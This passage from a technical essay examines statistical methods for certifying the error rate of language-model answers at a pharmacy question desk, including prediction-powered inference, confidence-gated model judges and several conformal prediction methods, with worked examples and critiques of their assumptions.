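The correction assumes that the judge's error rates, measured on one set of answers, hold for the answers it is grading. Fiedler's figures show that this assumption can fail badly. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's biology answers than Qwen 2.5's. Mistral Large had this difficulty as well as Gemma 4, so it can't be explained just by Gemma 4 being too lenient with a model from its own family. When the correction for biology applied the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models, it ranked the more accurate model below the other, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

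Prediction-powered inference needs no such assumption about the judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it for any setting with a few measured outcomes and many predicted ones. Suppose 10,000 of the desk's answers have passed the threshold, and a model judge marks 3.0% of them wrong. The desk draws another 500 such answers at random and has both the judge and a pharmacist mark them. The pharmacist marks 25 wrong (5.0%) and the judge marks 16 wrong (3.2%). The judge's figure on these 500 is 1.8 points too low, so the desk adds that difference to the 3.0% and estimates that 4.8% of the answers in the large set are wrong.

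The general formula, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives it, has a weight $\lambda$ that determines how much the judge counts:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{judge only}} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{both}} (z_j - \lambda g_j).$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 if the judge marks answer $j$ wrong and 0 otherwise, $z_j$ is the pharmacist's mark on the same scale, $U$ is 10,000 and $L$ is 500. The example uses $\lambda = 1$. The judge's marks in the two sums cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however poor the judge is.

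A good judge makes the estimate more precise. If the judge also marked wrong 14 of the 25 answers that the pharmacist marked wrong, the two disagree on 13 of the 500. The standard error is then 0.74 percentage points, compared with 0.97 for the pharmacist's marks alone. Without the judge, the pharmacist would have to mark about 875 answers to get the same precision. If the two disagreed on 20% of the answers, the standard error with $\lambda = 1$ would be about 2 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. A smaller $\lambda$ avoids this increase, and $\lambda = 0$ uses only the pharmacist's marks.

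The method assumes that the 500 answers are a random sample from the same population as the 10,000. If the pharmacist marks last month's answers, or only those the judge rated doubtful, the correction can be wrong by any amount. The method also treats the pharmacist's marks as the truth, so the 4.8% still leaves out any wrong answers the pharmacist marks as correct. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from a version of this estimator contained the true difference between two models about 95% of the time, even with poor judges.

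### A judge that may decline

The desk could also let a model judge mark only the answers for which its confidence is high. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for the task of choosing the better of two texts. The judge sees examples of how several people chose, imitates each person in turn, and gets a high confidence score if the imitations agree. A pair with a low score goes to a stronger judge, and if no judge's score is high enough, the system gives no verdict.

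The researchers set the confidence thresholds on pairs that people had already compared, testing them from strict to loose with the exact binomial limit. This guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration set, the system agrees with the majority of human annotators on at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the pairs it judges.

Jung and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 random splits of a dataset of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and $\delta = 10\%$. It judged 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of splits. They also tested GPT-4 with the loosest threshold at which its observed agreement reached 90%, with no allowance for sampling error. GPT-4 then judged 57.7% of pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. The models are old, but the comparison shows why the observed agreement needs a margin above the target.

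Majority opinion may be all there is to know about which summary is better. The shelf life of eye drops, however, doesn't depend on opinion. A desk that uses such a judge has to add up three kinds of answer:

- those that the judge marks wrong, say at most 5%;
- those that the judge passes but the pharmacists would reject, say at most 5%;
- those that are wrong but would get past both, say at most 4%.

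The true error rate is then at most 14%, but only for answers that the judge marked. If the desk drops the unmarked answers from its calibration set, the answers that remain are easier to grade and probably more often right. The desk should send the unmarked answers to a pharmacist instead.

### Questions with no correct candidate

Methods that return a set of sampled replies can drop hard cases in a similar way. If none of the ten replies sampled for a question is correct, no threshold can produce a set that contains a correct one. The guarantees of *ConU* and *TECP* therefore leave such questions out. *TECP* removes them before splitting the data into calibration and test sets, so its test set contains none of them either. *ConU* excludes them from the calibration set and assumes that every new question has a correct reply among its samples.

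An appendix to *ConU* argues for the assumption about new questions. All $N$ calibration questions have a correct reply, so by exchangeability a new question lacks one with probability at most $1/(N+1)$. This is circular, because the researchers removed the calibration questions that had no correct reply, and an unfiltered new question is not exchangeable with filtered ones. Suppose the desk starts with 1,000 questions and drops the 200 that have no correct reply. The argument then gives a new question at most a 1 in 801 chance of having no correct reply, although the actual chance is about 20%.

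Coverage for all questions is the coverage among the kept questions times the share kept. With 90% coverage and 80% kept, it is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%.$$

The results in *ConU* suggest that dropping questions without a correct reply affects coverage. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's main answer was right 37.9% of the time, yet its sets reached 100% coverage. Ten varied replies will often include a right one even if the main answer is wrong, and the grader, a similarity score with a threshold of 0.7, may have counted some wrong replies as right. But seven models all had at least 99% coverage on four datasets when the target was 99%, so the test sets probably left out questions without a correct reply. The sets were also hard to use, since picking the reply with the best score from each of LLaMA's sets gave a right answer only 40.8% of the time.

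*SAFER* counts a question without a correct reply as a miss. In its first stage it looks for the number of replies that brings the miss rate below a target $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10%, $\delta$ is 5%, and the desk has 1,000 calibration questions:

| Replies per question | Questions with no correct reply | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 | above 10% |
| 10 | 110 | above 10% |
| 15 | 80 | 9.6% |

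The desk would use 15 replies. If the limit stayed above 10% even with the most replies the desk could sample, the method would return no sets for this target. Trying several reply counts doesn't raise the failure probability here, because an extra reply can't turn a covered question into a miss.

The second stage removes doubtful replies. It sets a threshold that loses every correct reply for at most a share $\beta$ of the questions that have one. Dropping questions is legitimate at this stage because the first stage has already limited how many there are. A set contains a correct reply if sampling finds one and the filter keeps one, so the overall miss rate is at most

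$$1 - (1-\alpha)(1-\beta) = \alpha + \beta - \alpha\beta.$$

With both targets at 5%, the limit on the miss rate is 9.75%. On TriviaQA, five models had average miss rates between 7.7% and 8.9%. An earlier method, TRON, excludes questions without a correct reply when choosing the number of replies. With a first-stage target of 3%, its miss rate for OpenChat-3.5 was more than 6%, whereas *SAFER* stayed within the target.

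The proof does not support the theorem's claim that the combined limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration set. The second stage uses conformal risk control, which guarantees its limit only on average over calibration sets. A particular calibration set can therefore give a filter that loses more than $\beta$, and the probability of this can be much higher than $\delta$.

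The chance that a grader passes at least one wrong reply also grows with the number of replies, so a grader that is accurate enough for single answers may be too lenient for sets. Suppose all 15 replies to a question are wrong, and the grader passes each with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The chance that it passes at least one is $1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 26\%$, in which case the desk would wrongly count the question as covered.

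### Replies that are typical of the model

Some conformal methods do without marks. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, score each reply by how closely it resembles the others. They turn each text into a list of numbers with length 1 and compute

$$e_i = \sqrt{\sum_j \cos^2\theta_{ij}},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between replies $i$ and $j$. With $n$ replies, $e_i$ is $\sqrt{n}$ if they all point the same way and 1 if reply $i$ is unrelated to the rest. The method keeps replies that are typical enough, with a threshold that it sets by ranking earlier replies.

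The resulting set is guaranteed to contain the model's next reply with probability at least $1-\alpha$, assuming that the batches of replies are independent draws from one distribution and that the replies within each batch are exchangeable. The guarantee doesn't cover the right answer, and by the two-worlds argument it couldn't, since the set is the same under key A and key B.

Suppose nine of ten replies are "four weeks" and one is "two weeks", and the cosine between the two answers is 0.5. Each "four weeks" reply scores $\sqrt{9 + 0.25} \approx 3.04$, close to the maximum of 3.16, and the "two weeks" reply scores $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.25} \approx 1.80$. A threshold between the two scores keeps "four weeks" and discards "two weeks", even if the manufacturer has shortened the shelf life to two weeks. The desk can call a typical reply reliable only if it assumes that typical replies are usually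 right. Tests by Ma and colleagues showed how often even unanimous answers are wrong.

If a set contains at least 90% of the replies the model would give, and the model gives the right answer more than 10% of the time, the set must contain some wording of the right answer. But the desk can't tell from the replies whether the model gives the right answer that often, and the set may also contain wrong answers.

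Pang and colleagues also describe an "alignment" step that ties the typicality score to factual quality. The developer measures how far past replies are from reference answers and chooses a strictness at which the replies kept are less wrong than those discarded. The software then needs no labels for new questions, but the guarantee depends on the labels for the old ones. The guarantee only compares the two groups, so the replies kept can all be wrong if the discarded ones are worse.

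The proof requires that a stricter filter never turn a pass into a failure. The paper's criterion compares the worst replies in each group, which doesn't ensure this unless it uses only the single worst reply. If the most typical reply is wrong, a very strict filter can discard many right answers and keep the error.

In the experiments, filtering improved the average quality of the replies on every dataset. However, the researchers had added artificial outliers, which a typicality score removes easily. A wrong answer that the model repeats is a harder test. The sets sometimes missed even their target for the model's own replies. On NQ-Open, they contained 89.0% of held-out replies when the target was 95%, which the researchers attribute to small batches of nearly identical replies.

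### Several acceptable answers, and disputed ones

Some questions have more than one right answer. If a manufacturer sells a tablet both with and without lactose, "yes" and "no" are each right for some customers who ask whether it contains lactose. A grader with only one reference answer will reject the other, which makes the certified error rate too high. A grader that accepts either will pass "no" for a customer whose tablet contains lactose. The desk can avoid both errors by asking which version the customer has, or by counting an answer as correct only if it mentions both versions.

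On other questions the experts disagree, for example about whether a mild interaction between two medicines matters. Suppose three pharmacists mark each answer. They all pass 70% of the answers, and on the other 30% two pass the answer and one rejects it. The error rate then depends on the rule for combining their marks:

| An answer is wrong if | Error rate |
|---|---|
| most of the pharmacists reject it | 0% |
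| one pharmacist, chosen at random, rejects it | 10% |
| any of the pharmacists rejects it | 30% |

With the same answers and marks, the desk could certify a 5% target under the majority rule but not under the others. It has to choose the rule before it sees the marks and state that rule in the guarantee. Under the majority rule, customers don't see the disagreement, and the pharmacist at their own branch might give them different advice. Under either of the other rules, a better model may not help, because at least one pharmacist may object whatever the answer is. The desk can then meet the target only by declining disputed questions. A good confidence score can help find these questions. Jung and colleagues report that their system tended to decline the pairs that people found subjective.
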